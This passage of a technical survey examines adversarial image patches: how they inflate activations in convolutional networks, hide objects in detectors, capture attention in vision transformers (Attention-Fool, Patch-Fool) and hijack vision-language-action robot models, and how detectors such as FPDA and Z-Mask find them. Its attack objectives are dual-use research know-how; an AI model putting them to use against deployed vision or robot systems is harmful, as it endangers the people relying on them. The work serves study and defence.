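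The architecture does not fix this group. When Labarbarie and colleagues optimised a patch only for the channels that the noise had changed most, those channels changed about ten times as much, but the attack became less effective. The response also depends on the network's exact weights. In ResNet-18, the original patch barely changed the features around it, and accuracy fell only from 70.14% to 62.99%. They also tracked the effect of a patch made for the classifier Darknet-19 while retraining that network as an object detector. The effect on the features shrank quickly, and after 600 training steps the most affected channels were mostly different ones. Strong colours and sharp edges in a patch are therefore not enough to produce large activations in every network.

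In 2025, Byrd Victorica and colleagues added one, two or four patches to each of 3,334 ImageNet photographs and recorded feature maps from ResNet-50. Their detector uses the first convolutional layer. For each map, they counted the positions whose summed activation reached a given fraction of the map's maximum, then varied that fraction from 0 to 1. The curves for clean and patched images had substantially different shapes, although they overlapped at some thresholds. Because each map is measured relative to its own maximum, the curves show how activation is distributed, not how large it is. A patch can evidently alter that distribution even before the first stage in Yu and colleagues' table, where the ratio was close to 1.

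In 2026, Claudel and colleagues extended the observation to networks that match photographs of the same person. In their maps of squared activations from the last feature layer, nearly all of the visible activity across the face is at the patch. Squaring exaggerates this contrast. They show example images but report no norms that would indicate the size of the effect.

Searches up to October 2026 found no comparable measurement for ConvNeXt or similar recent convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues' follow-up on suppressing feature norms appeared in a journal in January 2025, but its identifier dates from 2023. The figures for ResNet-50 may not apply to these newer networks, because the required peak depends on the effective receptive field. ConvNeXt also uses layer normalisation where ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, so the result could depend on whether the measurement is taken before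 or after that step.

### Meaningful and meaningless patterns in LanCe

Xu and colleagues asked a more general question in 2019: how strongly can an input activate a single neuron if it doesn't have to look like anything? They used activation maximisation, which works on the image and leaves the network unchanged. Starting from an input $X$, they computed how each pixel affects the activation $A$ of one neuron and moved the pixels in the direction that increases it:

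$$X \leftarrow X+\eta\,\frac{\partial A(X)}{\partial X}$$

Repeating the update many times with step size $\eta$ produces a pattern that activates the neuron strongly. The usual version of the method adds constraints and references from natural images to keep the result recognisable. Xu and colleagues obtained three patterns this way that showed identifiable objects and had an average activation of 3.5, while three patterns made without the constraints and references had no recognisable content and an average activation of 110, about 31 times as high.

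The comparison shows that neurons can respond far more strongly than they do to recognisable images. An attacker could use this to create large activations, because the input doesn't have to be recognisable. But the averages cover only three patterns each, and the second set had fewer constraints, so some increase was inevitable. Xu and colleagues also didn't paste these patterns into photographs. They optimised the whole input to maximise one neuron, whereas a patch controls a few per cent of the pixels and must raise a class score. The factor of 31 is therefore not an estimate of a patch's effect on feature norms, and it doesn't conflict with Yu and colleagues' much smaller ratios.

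LanCe's defence gives indirect evidence about how real patches affect activations. It finds the position with the highest summed activation in the last convolutional layer, cuts out the corresponding part of the image, and flags an attack based only on how the cut-out's frequency content compares with a typical pattern for the predicted class. Xu and colleagues report that this detected 91% of attacks on Inception-V3, 90% on VGG-16 and 89% on ResNet-18. A cut-out that missed the patch would rarely have been flagged, so the strongest activation must usually have been at the patch in all three networks.

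### How far from the patch the effect reaches

In these convolutional networks, the unusually long feature vectors are at the patch, not in distant parts of the map. Yu and colleagues plotted the mean change in the final map against distance from the patch and found that it declined smoothly from the patch's centre, similar to a Gaussian. Their norm maps of Conv4-6 and Conv5-3 for an example image also show the large norms concentrated at the patch.

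Feature vectors change over a wider area than the one where they become unusually long. If the change declines as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 71 pixels, it falls from a peak of 3.39 to about 2.3 two cells away, 1.4 three cells away and 0.3 five cells away. A vector three cells from the patch could therefore change by more than the mean clean norm and still be no longer than a typical clean vector. These values are estimates from the fitted shape, but they illustrate why a map of changes looks more spread out than a map of norms.

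Labarbarie and colleagues' patch is a harder test of whether changes stay local, because their objective counted only changes outside the patch area and so gave the attacker a reason to create strong effects at a distance. Averaged over 1,000 images, the changes were still concentrated around the patch, while the faint noise changed the whole map. Changes are confined even more strictly in networks with deliberately small receptive fields. *PatchGuard* relies on this, because a patch that can reach only a few local features has to make them abnormally large.

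Pooling carries this local change into a classifier's output, but object detectors usually have no such step. A detector such as YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts objects separately for each cell, so a patch that hides an object on the other side of the image must affect the prediction there in some other way.

### Patches that hide objects they do not touch

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested whether a patch can make a detector miss objects that the patch does not overlap. For each object category, they optimised a patch to make YOLOv2 miss that category. They placed the patch, 100 by 100 pixels, in the top-left corner of 416 by 416 pixel images and kept only images in which it overlapped no object of the attacked category. They measured the result as mean average precision (mAP), a score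 out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

On new images, the patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. In a related trial with a separate patch for each image, mAP fell from 76.04 to 55.42, but a white square left it at 76.33 and random noise at 76.20. The drop therefore came from the optimised pattern rather than the presence of a square. The drop varied widely between categories. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79.25 to 29.66, while the score for dining tables barely changed.

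Saha and colleagues then changed the detector to find out how the patch's influence travelled.

| Version of YOLOv2 | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Filters after layer 16 reduced to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
| Trained on images with out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Trained to ignore areas outside each object's box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |

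A 1 by 1 filter combines channels at a single position and does not mix information between neighbouring positions. With such filters in the later layers, the receptive field was smaller and the attack failed completely. This is strong evidence that the patch's influence spreads through ordinary convolutions, although the modified detector also performed much worse on clean images.

A wide receptive field lets the patch affect distant predictions, but only if the detector has learned to use distant context. Saha and colleagues trained the third version in the table on objects pasted into unrelated scenes, which made surroundings a less reliable clue. The loss fell by about three quarters, although the architecture stayed the same. For the last version, they penalised gradients from outside an object's bounding box, which roughly halved the loss and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Both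 results suggest that the patch exploits the detector's learned reliance on context, such as the sky around an aeroplane.

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, found a similar effect in the newer YOLOv3 with one patch meant to suppress every object in the image. Because the patch could cover objects, they counted how many detections disappeared relative to the same image with a white square in the same place. A patch covering 5.78% of the image removed 73.5% of detections on average when they varied its position during training. A patch trained at one fixed position removed 95% there, but only about 18% when shifted by as little as one pixel. Long-range suppression can therefore depend on precise alignment unless the attacker trains the patch at many positions. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) calls patches that act on the whole scene "global" and those that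 must overlap the object they hide "local".

False detections at a patch can lower a detector's mAP even if the detector still finds the real objects. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) reports an mAP as low as 7.2 with a patch at random positions, but this patch also attracted most of the detector's region proposals, the areas it selects as likely to contain an object. Saha and colleagues addressed this problem by removing false detections that overlapped the patch from their scores, so their smaller drop is better evidence that a patch affects the detection of objects away from it.

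None of these detector trials measured feature norms, so it is unknown whether the patch hides distant objects by producing long feature vectors near itself. It could, because a strong activation combined with a negative weight lowers a score. Labarbarie and colleagues come closest to testing this link. They optimised a patch only to change features outside the patch area in the last feature layer of Darknet-19, the network inside YOLOv2. On images where the patch touched no object, it lowered mAP from 72.77 to 59.04, compared with 52.29 for the attack of Saha and colleagues. Disturbing the features is therefore enough to hide many objects, but a patch optimised for the detector's predictions hides more.

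## Attention experiments in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, a patch can reach every other token in a single attention layer, and the weight it receives there depends partly on content that the attacker controls. If a token puts a share $a$ of its attention on the patch, the attention head returns

$$a\,v_{\text{patch}}+(1-a)\,\bar{v}_{\text{rest}}$$

where $v_{\text{patch}}$ is the patch's value vector and $\bar{v}_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted average of all the other values. If $a$ is 0.99 for every token, a single layer sends almost the same vector to every position in the image. The residual connection limits the damage by preserving each token's earlier content. A patch that captures one head also leaves the layer's other heads intact.

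### How one key captures an attention head

Before the softmax, the score that a query $q$ gives a key $k$ is

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. An attacker can therefore raise the score by lengthening the patch's key or by turning it towards the queries. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a moderate difference between two scores becomes a large ratio between two weights.

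In a network with 197 tokens and 64-dimensional queries, $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 8. If the query and all keys have length 8, and every key has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the query, then every score is 0.8 and each token gets 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. The table shows the effect of changing only the patch's key.

| Change to the patch's key | Length | Cosine | Score | Share of attention |
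|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5% |
| Five times as long | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 11% |
| Ten times as long | 80 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 87% |
| Turned towards the query | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 58% |
| Turned and twice as long | 16 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 99.9% |
| Ten times as long, turned slightly away | 80 | −0.1 | −8.0 | under 0.001% |

An unusually long key is neither necessary nor sufficient for capturing attention. A key of ordinary length can capture most of the attention if it points in the right direction. Extra length only amplifies the effect of the key's direction, and in the last row it leaves the patch's token with almost no attention from this query.

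The matrix that turns tokens into keys stretches some directions far more than others, so a patch can get a long key from a token of ordinary length by turning the token towards one of those directions. It cannot lengthen the key simply by making the token longer, because of layer normalisation.

### Why ordinary gradients neglect the attention weights

An attacker who only maximises the network's classification loss may never find these keys. Lovisotto and colleagues explain why by differentiating one attention head. With $A(X)$ as the attention weights for the tokens $X$, and $1_X$ as a matrix of ones with the same shape as $X$, the product rule gives

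$$\nabla_X\big(A(X)XW_V\big)=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))X+A(X)1_X\big]W_V$$

The first term in the bracket describes how the patch changes the attention weights, and the second describes how it changes the values with the weights held fixed. In the first six layers of several vision transformers, the first term was typically about 20 times smaller than the second. A gradient-based attack therefore treats the weights as nearly constant and mostly changes the content that the patch's token passes on.

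The cause is the shape of the softmax. In the example above, raising the score of an ordinary key by 1 increases its share of attention only from 0.5% to 1.4%, but raising it by 10 increases the share to 99%. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny step, so it does not reflect the large gain from a bigger one. The curve is also flat when one key already has nearly all the attention.

The factor of 20 does not hold at every depth. Lovisotto and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 images and all twelve layers. In the last layer, the ratio of the first term to the second ranged from 0.10 for DeiT-B to 0.47 for ViT-S, so the first term was only about two to ten times smaller. ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B are the tiny, small and base versions of the original vision transformer, and DeiT is a variant that needs no training data beyond ImageNet. ViT models tended to have higher ratios in late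 layers than DeiT models and were also easier to attack. This fits the explanation, but a handful of networks is too small a sample to establish it.

### Conditions that make attention easy to redirect

The same team studied the weights in isolation, using random tokens instead of images. Each feature had mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The queries were the tokens multiplied by $-w$, and the keys were the tokens multiplied by $w$. The attacker could change each feature of a single token by at most $\varepsilon$, and succeeded if that token's key received at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. The change needed for success shrank as the weight scale $w$, the dimension $d_k$ or $|\mu|$ increased.

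A short calculation accounts for all three effects. If the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every feature of the token, its score with an average query rises by

$$w^2\,\varepsilon\,\mu\sqrt{d_k}$$

and this rise varies between queries with a standard deviation of $w^2\varepsilon$. With $w$ and $\varepsilon$ both 1 and $\mu$ at zero, about half of the scores rise and half fall. With $\mu$ at 0.5 and 64 dimensions, the average rise is 4 with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly every query moves towards the patch. Geometrically, an off-centre mean puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another. A key that moves towards the distant cluster of queries gets closer to all of them at once.

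Trained networks meet these conditions to some extent. Their query dimensions are large, and the learned gain and bias of layer normalisation move the inputs off centre. To assess the weight scale, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of $W_QW_K^{\top}$, the product of the query and key matrices. This value is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector. After training, it was 60.96 in the first layer of ViT-B and 4.83 in the sixth, compared with 0.80 and 1.21 for random weights.

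These values give the greatest possible amplification in one direction, which a real patch may be unable to achieve. DeiT-B had even larger singular values than ViT-B, from 175.28 in the first layer to 28.72 in the sixth, yet it withstood the attacks better. The singular values make the weakness plausible in trained networks, but they do not predict which network is weaker.

### Attention-Fool on classifiers

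To get around the flat parts of the softmax, Lovisotto and colleagues built an attack called Attention-Fool that works directly on the scores. For one head with $n$ queries, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $k_i$ is the key of the patch's token. A second version uses only the query of the class token, whose final state determines the classification. Both versions combine all heads and layers through a smooth maximum, $\log\sum e^x$, which rewards a large gain in a few heads over tiny gains in all of them. The attacker adds this term to the ordinary classification loss.

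Before computing the scores, the attack rescales the queries and keys so that their average length in each head is 1. Without this step, ViT-B still classified about 80% of attacked images correctly, probably because the losses of different heads were not comparable. The rescaling uses the average length of all keys, so the patch's key can still become longer than the rest.

The main test used an untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, the team optimised a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top-left corner for 250 steps. The patch covered 0.5% of the image and filled exactly one image square. The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage. With momentum, each step follows an average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one.

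| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (clean accuracy) | 80.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary loss | 55.1 | 13.5 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary and class-token attention loss | – | 2.6 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary loss with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| Both losses with momentum | – | 0.1 | 13.1 |

The attention loss clearly strengthens the attack on ViT-B, but momentum alone helps almost as much there and far more on DeiT-B. The apparent robustness of these networks therefore came partly from poor optimisation in general, and only partly from neglected attention weights. ViT-B was also much less robust than ResNet-50 under the ordinary loss, which does not target attention. The attention loss made the biggest difference on a version of ViT-B that takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, where the patch covered only 0.17% of the input. With momentum, it reduced robust accuracy from 13.2%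 to 1.9%.

When the attacker wanted one specific wrong class, the attention loss helped little or not at all. With momentum, the success rate on ViT-B rose only from 42.7% to 43.6%, and without momentum it fell from 30.0% to 19.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two losses need different relative weights in this case. Another reason may be that drawing attention away from the object is enough to cause some error, but producing a chosen class requires the patch's value vector to carry evidence for that class.

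Placing the patch in a corner favours ResNet-50, the convolutional network, which is consistent with its higher bound for corner patches. When Lovisotto and colleagues repeated the test with the patch at the centre, ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while DeiT-B's fell only from 13.1% to 11.7%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 19.

### Attention-Fool on an object detector

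The clearest evidence that a patch can act through a single token comes from DETR, a detector that feeds a ResNet's final feature map into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 images from COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday scenes. They put the patch near the top-left corner and optimised it for 1,000 steps to make DETR report background instead of objects. They excluded objects that the patch mostly covered, so the scores reflect detection elsewhere in the image.

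With a ResNet-101 backbone, the clean score was 54.4 mAP. A 64 by 64 pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, lowered it to 31.8 with the ordinary loss and to 2.07 when the attacker added an attention loss on the first transformer layer. The attention loss alone lowered it to 2.05, so the attacker could hide nearly all objects without computing anything from the detector's output.

This result depended heavily on the backbone. With ResNet-50, the combined attack reduced mAP to 21.0, and the attention loss alone reduced it to 29.5. With smaller patches, the attention loss alone was sometimes weaker than the ordinary loss.

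The team then tested whether the effect came from the token they had targeted. A patch in DETR alters several tokens, because the ResNet spreads its influence before the transformer begins. They therefore replaced only the targeted unit of the feature map with the same unit from the clean image. Under the pure attention attack on the ResNet-101 version, this raised the score from 2.05 to 50.7, so one token out of at least 625 caused almost all of the damage, although this token supplies a value as well as a key. Under the ordinary attack, the score barely changed, from 31.8 to 33.4, so that attack must have worked through several tokens. Because the replacement is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than an attention map.

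### Patch-Fool and the limits of an attention loss

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar attack, Patch-Fool, at about the same time. It first runs the unaltered image through the model and selects the image square that receives the most attention in the fifth layer. It then optimises the square's pixels to increase both the classification loss and the attention the square receives from all tokens. Unlike Attention-Fool, Patch-Fool measures this attention after the softmax.

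In tests on 2,500 ImageNet images, adding the attention loss to the classification loss lowered DeiT-B's robust accuracy only slightly, from 22.12% to 18.95%. Even this reduction required a correction that removes the conflicting part of the two gradients when they point in opposing directions. When Fu and colleagues added the losses without this correction, robust accuracy rose to 63.46%. Choosing the square at random also made little difference, leaving DeiT-B's robust accuracy at 24.76%.

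Lovisotto and colleagues also tested Patch-Fool's attention loss in their own set-up, with a fixed corner position and a different optimiser. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy, far more than under their own losses. This fits their argument that a loss computed after the softmax has tiny gradients because the softmax does. Most of Patch-Fool's strength comes from the ordinary loss on a fully replaced square, so its success against transformers is weak evidence that attackers need to target attention.

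### Transformers and convolutional networks with matched training

The networks in these comparisons differ in their training as well as their architecture. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) removed the training difference by training ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a network of similar size and accuracy. They attacked images that both networks had classified correctly, using Karmon and colleagues' method with up to 10,000 steps. One adversarial square of 16 by 16 pixels fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two squares, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%.

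Ordinary corruption had the opposite effect, harming DeiT-small less than ResNet-50. When Gu and colleagues applied severe noise, blur and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 squares, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. Their attention maps suggest that attention explains both results, because the transformer pays less attention to corrupted squares on the main object, but an attacker can design a square that attracts attention.

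To compare the two types of network, they computed how strongly each pixel influenced the score of the correct class. The adversarial patch covered 0.5% of the image but accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, compared with 0.42% in ResNet-50. The most influential pixel lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.17% for ResNet-50. The patch therefore had a disproportionate influence in the transformer, but the most influential pixel was usually elsewhere. Gu and colleagues' theoretical account makes the much stronger assumption that the patch takes nearly all of the attention. The gradient measurements cannot refute this assumption, because gradients can be small when the softmax is saturated.

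Comparing architectures gives better evidence for the role of attention. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of squares as a vision transformer but has no attention. One adversarial square fooled it in 31.4% of cases, about the same rate as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. Global attention is therefore a more likely cause of the weakness than cutting the image into squares alone, although these architectures also differ in other ways.

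Gu and colleagues also divided all attention scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly. They report that this made vision transformers more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 reduces the redirected key's share of attention from 58% to 8%. An attacker may be able to compensate, since doubling the redirected key's length restores its score and gives it 67% of the attention.

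*PatchGuard*, a 2025 study of anomaly detection (unrelated to the 2020 defence of the same name), sorted brain scans into five groups by how many tokens the last layer attended to, and found that attacks succeeded less often when attention was more widely spread. This fits the temperature result, but the study did not use adversarial patches, and the scans in the five groups may have differed in other respects.

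### Why studies disagreed about robustness

Before these patch studies, several groups had concluded that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but they had mostly tested faint noise over the whole image. Fu and colleagues compared DeiT-S, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, under both kinds of attack. DeiT-S was 18.7 points more accurate under faint noise but 16.3 points less accurate when the attacker could replace one square of the image.

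They then varied the attack between these two extremes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent when the attacker may alter only one square.

| Limit on the attack | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each colour value changes by at most 8 of 255 steps | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| Each colour value changes by at most 128 of 255 steps | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| Attacker may alter about a tenth of the pixels | 69.0 | 57.0 |
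| Attacker may alter about four fifths of the pixels | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| No limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |

The transformer is more robust to weak or sparse changes and less robust to strong and dense ones. A plausible reason is that the network computes each token from a single square of the image. A 16 by 16 square contains 768 colour values, as many values as a token has in the Base version of the model. An attacker who fills the square can therefore control almost all of the token's initial content, while a faint or sparse change shifts it only slightly.

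Alignment with the grid of squares has a similar effect. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) found that transformers were about as robust as ResNets when the altered areas were smaller than a token, and less robust when they filled one. In Gu and colleagues' tests, placing the patch at random instead of aligning it with a square reduced the fooling rate for DeiT-small from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than ResNet-50's 30.6%.

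They also moved finished patches to new positions. On DeiT-small, shifting a patch by one pixel reduced its fooling rate to 0.3%. Shifting it by exactly one square reduced the rate to 8.4%, compared with 0.3% on ResNet-50. A patch that stays aligned with the squares therefore keeps some of its effect, but loses most of it.

The choice of networks can also change the result. Joshi and colleagues reported that ResNets could be up to about 30 percentage points more accurate under a one-square attack. ResNet-101 kept 49.5% accuracy, but ResNet-50 kept only 19.9%, compared with DeiT's 17.3%, a difference of about eight of the 300 test images. Training methods matter as well. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small images with two techniques that rescale its weights and activations. A patch fooled the network in 51.3% of cases with the first technique alone and 71.1% with both, although the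 architecture was otherwise the same.

The matched comparison and the centre-placement test make it likely that standard vision transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets to a patch that fills a whole square, though the size of the gap remains uncertain. The finding also applies mainly to patches fitted to a single image, which Gu and colleagues found hardly worked on other images. Yu and colleagues measured feature norms in ResNet-50 with a universal patch, so their results differ from these in both the type of attack and the type of network.

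### Attention weights and token norms

A large attention weight does not imply a large token. What a patch adds to another token through one head is its attention weight times its value vector, so the size of the contribution is

$$a\,\lVert v_{\text{patch}}\rVert$$

A patch can increase this contribution by raising its attention weight, lengthening its value vector, or both. The attention studies provide evidence mainly about the weight. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised attention scores, which depend on both the length and the direction of a key. Their plots show the patch's key moving towards the queries, but not whether it grew longer, changed direction, or both. Gu and colleagues examined gradients and attention maps, and Fu and colleagues used attention weights. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence that alters suspicious tokens, likewise describes the attack as inflating attention to the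 patch's token.

The DETR experiments come closest to connecting the two quantities. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR's first transformer layer because they suspected that large activations from the ResNet made it especially fragile. If so, the long feature vectors that patches produce in convolutional networks would become long keys in the transformer. Replacing the targeted token with its clean version showed that the token mattered, but this test could not separate the effect of its length from that of its direction.

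To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the norm of the patch's token before and after layer normalisation, the norms of its key and value, and the cosine similarity between its key and the queries. They would also need these measurements on clean images, since some transformers produce high-norm tokens without an attack.

### Patches against robot-control models

Recent attacks on robots offer some evidence on size and direction. They target vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the image into tokens and a language model processes them together with the instruction's tokens. A patch in the camera's view can therefore affect how the model relates words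 to parts of the scene.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured this effect as a change in attention share. For the instruction tokens that attend most to the image, they computed the share of that attention that goes to the squares under the patch, then subtracted the share that the same squares receive without the patch. They trained a universal patch to increase this difference. Other terms in the training objective moved the image features away from their clean values and shifted the patch's meaning away from the instruction.

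Lu and colleagues optimised the patch on the publicly available OpenVLA model and tested it on retrained versions of that model in a robot simulator. These versions completed 97.0% of tasks without a patch and 61.5% with it. They then removed parts of the objective one at a time, making a new patch each time. A higher task success rate means a weaker attack.

| Part removed from the objective | Tasks completed (%) |
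|---|---:|
| None | 61.5 |
| Attention share | 62.5 |
| Size of the feature change | 64.0 |
| Direction of the feature change | 70.8 |
| Both feature terms | 85.8 |

Each figure comes from 400 trials, so differences of one to three points could easily be chance. Only removing the direction term, or both feature terms, clearly weakened the attack. Explicitly targeting attention was therefore unnecessary in this test, much as in Patch-Fool, although a patch made without the attention term could still have attracted attention as a side effect. The test also doesn't fully separate size from direction, because turning a feature vector increases its distance from the clean one.

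Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Patch-Fool, argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a vision-language-action model must locate its own robot arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their attack targets only the direction of feature vectors. The patch makes the real arm's features as different as possible from their clean values, and makes its own tokens resemble those of an arm. In their example attention maps, an earlier attack split attention between the arm and the patch, while theirs moved almost all of it to the patch.

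The patch raised the failure rate from 16% to 100% on the OpenVLA version used to make it. An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate on the same version to 66.2%, compared with 26.8% for random noise, so a patch can do considerable harm by resembling something the model relies on. On eleven other models, the failure rate with the adversarial patch averaged 61.6% and ranged from 12.4% to 100%. The attack's objective compares features only by cosine similarity, which ignores their norms, so tokens with any norm could have satisfied it equally well.

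## Tests of large activations as a sign of a patch

If patches generally cause unusually large activations, a program should be able to detect patched images from those activations alone. Researchers have built several such patch detectors and tested them on classifiers, object detectors, segmentation networks and depth estimators. Yu and colleagues measured feature norms only in classifiers, so the patch detectors test how general the effect is. They test this less directly than measuring norms would, because their definitions of "large" differ.

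### Summing activations in one layer

The simplest detectors add up the strongest activations in one layer and flag the image if the total exceeds a threshold. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) introduced HyperNeuron, which detects universal attacks by looking for such "hyper-activations". The Fast Patch Detection Algorithm (FPDA), a closely related detector from 2022, is for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel.

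*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Rossolini, 2025) describes how FPDA scores an image. At each position of the chosen layer, FPDA keeps only the largest absolute activation across channels. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed from 1,000 clean images, and then discards every value below the 99.9th percentile of the clean values. The score is the sum of the remaining values. On a map of 64 by 128 positions, for example, an ordinary image would have about eight positions above the cut-off. A patch on 8.6% of the image covers about 700 positions, so the sum can rise steeply even if only some of them are unusually active.

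Rossolini tested FPDA on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving car research, with patches covering 2% to 9% of the image. In the segmentation network BiSeNet, the scores of clean and patched images did not overlap, so one threshold could separate them without error. Larger patches had higher scores. HyperNeuron was about as accurate but increased the network's running time by 20% to 50%. FPDA added much less because it keeps one value per position instead of one per channel.

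This result extends the evidence to networks that the bound for pooled classifiers does not cover. A segmentation network classifies each pixel from that pixel's own feature vector, so a patch does not have to outweigh an average over the whole map. Rossolini adapts the argument to this case. Let $h$ be the clean feature vector of one pixel, $\hat{h}$ the change the patch causes there, and $\bar{w}$ the target class's weights minus the true class's. The pixel changes class if

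$$\lVert\hat{h}\rVert\cos(\hat{h},\bar{w})+\lVert h\rVert\cos(h,\bar{w})>0$$

If a universal patch pushes the features straight along $\bar{w}$, the change must be longer than $\alpha\lVert h\rVert$, where $\alpha=-\cos(h,\bar{w})$. Rossolini takes $\alpha$ to be about 1 in a well-trained network and concludes that the patch must produce a strong over-activation. The inequality alone does not imply this. If the clean vector points along the true class's weights, and the two classes have orthogonal weights of equal length, then $\alpha$ is 0.71 and the patched vector can be shorter than the clean one, as in a pooled classifier. Rossolini gets a larger value by requiring the target class to win by a wide margin.

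The distance between a patch and the pixels it alters is a better reason to expect large activations. If the patch's influence falls off as a Gaussian, changing a pixel two standard deviations away requires a change at the patch about 7.4 times as large as the change at that pixel. With $\alpha$ at 0.71, the change at the patch is 5.2 times the clean norm. At one standard deviation, it is only 1.2 times. This argument therefore applies mainly to patches that alter distant parts of the scene. Some networks also give a patch a direct path to distant pixels. BiSeNet averages over its whole feature map to decide how strongly to weight each channel, and Rossolini's preliminary experiments suggest that this helps a patch influence those pixels.

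### How Z-Mask finds the patch

A summed score can flag an image but does not show where the patch is. *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) introduced Z-Mask, a method designed to find the patch's pixels and cover them. It works with existing convolutional networks without changing their weights.

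Z-Mask first converts the activations of several layers into Z-scores, using each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over 500 clean images:

$$z=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An activation with a higher Z-score can contribute less to the feature norm. Suppose one channel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. An activation of 1.1 in the first channel has a Z-score of 20, while an activation of 9 in the second has a Z-score of only 2 but contributes far more to the norm.

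The next step suppresses isolated peaks, because a patch is a connected area. Z-Mask averages the Z-scores over a large sliding window, then repeats this with smaller windows. It multiplies each result by the previous one, scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1:

$$a_i=\text{AvgPool}_i(z)\odot\frac{a_{i-1}}{\lVert a_{i-1}\rVert_\infty},\qquad a_0=1$$

In a window of 10 by 10 positions, a single Z-score of 30 surrounded by zeros averages 0.3, while a solid block of Z-scores of 3 averages 3. After averaging, the block stands out more, although its highest value was ten times lower. Z-Mask uses large windows to find the general area and small ones to sharpen its outline. It then averages the absolute values across channels to produce a heatmap for the layer, so unusually low activations also count.

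Z-Mask combines these heatmaps into two by taking the maximum at each pixel. The shallow heatmap $H_S$ uses early layers, and the deep heatmap $H_D$ also includes later ones. Rossolini and colleagues observed that the shallow heatmap outlines active areas precisely but often cannot distinguish a patch from an ordinary object. The deep heatmap separates the two well but locates them less precisely. Early filters respond to small patterns such as edges and strong colours, which many natural objects contain. In their experiments, strong activations from natural objects did not persist in deeper layers, whereas those from patches grew. Yu and colleagues' measurements in ResNet-50, where the ratio rises from stage to stage, are consistent with this.

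To get both precision and discrimination, Z-Mask uses the deep heatmap to select a region and the shallow heatmap to outline the patch within it. A smooth threshold on $H_D$ gives the region, which Z-Mask multiplies by $H_S$. A second smooth threshold turns the product into a soft mask $\tilde{M}$ with values between 0 and 1. The two thresholds have only eight adjustable numbers in total, which Rossolini and colleagues fitted on images with patches in known positions. The detection score is the average of the combined heatmaps over the mask:

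$$d=\frac{\sum H_S\odot H_D\odot\tilde{M}}{\sum\tilde{M}}$$

If $d$ exceeds a final threshold, Z-Mask blacks out every pixel where $\tilde{M}$ is above 0.5 and runs the network again on the masked image. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction.

The trials only partly test the division between shallow and deep layers. According to the settings in Rossolini's thesis, the segmentation networks BiSeNet and DDRNet each use a single layer for both heatmaps, which differ only in the size of their averaging windows. For the object detector Faster R-CNN, even the "deep" heatmap uses only layers near the input. The results therefore show that combining the heatmaps works, but only some of the networks could show the benefit of comparing depths.

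### Trials with digital patches

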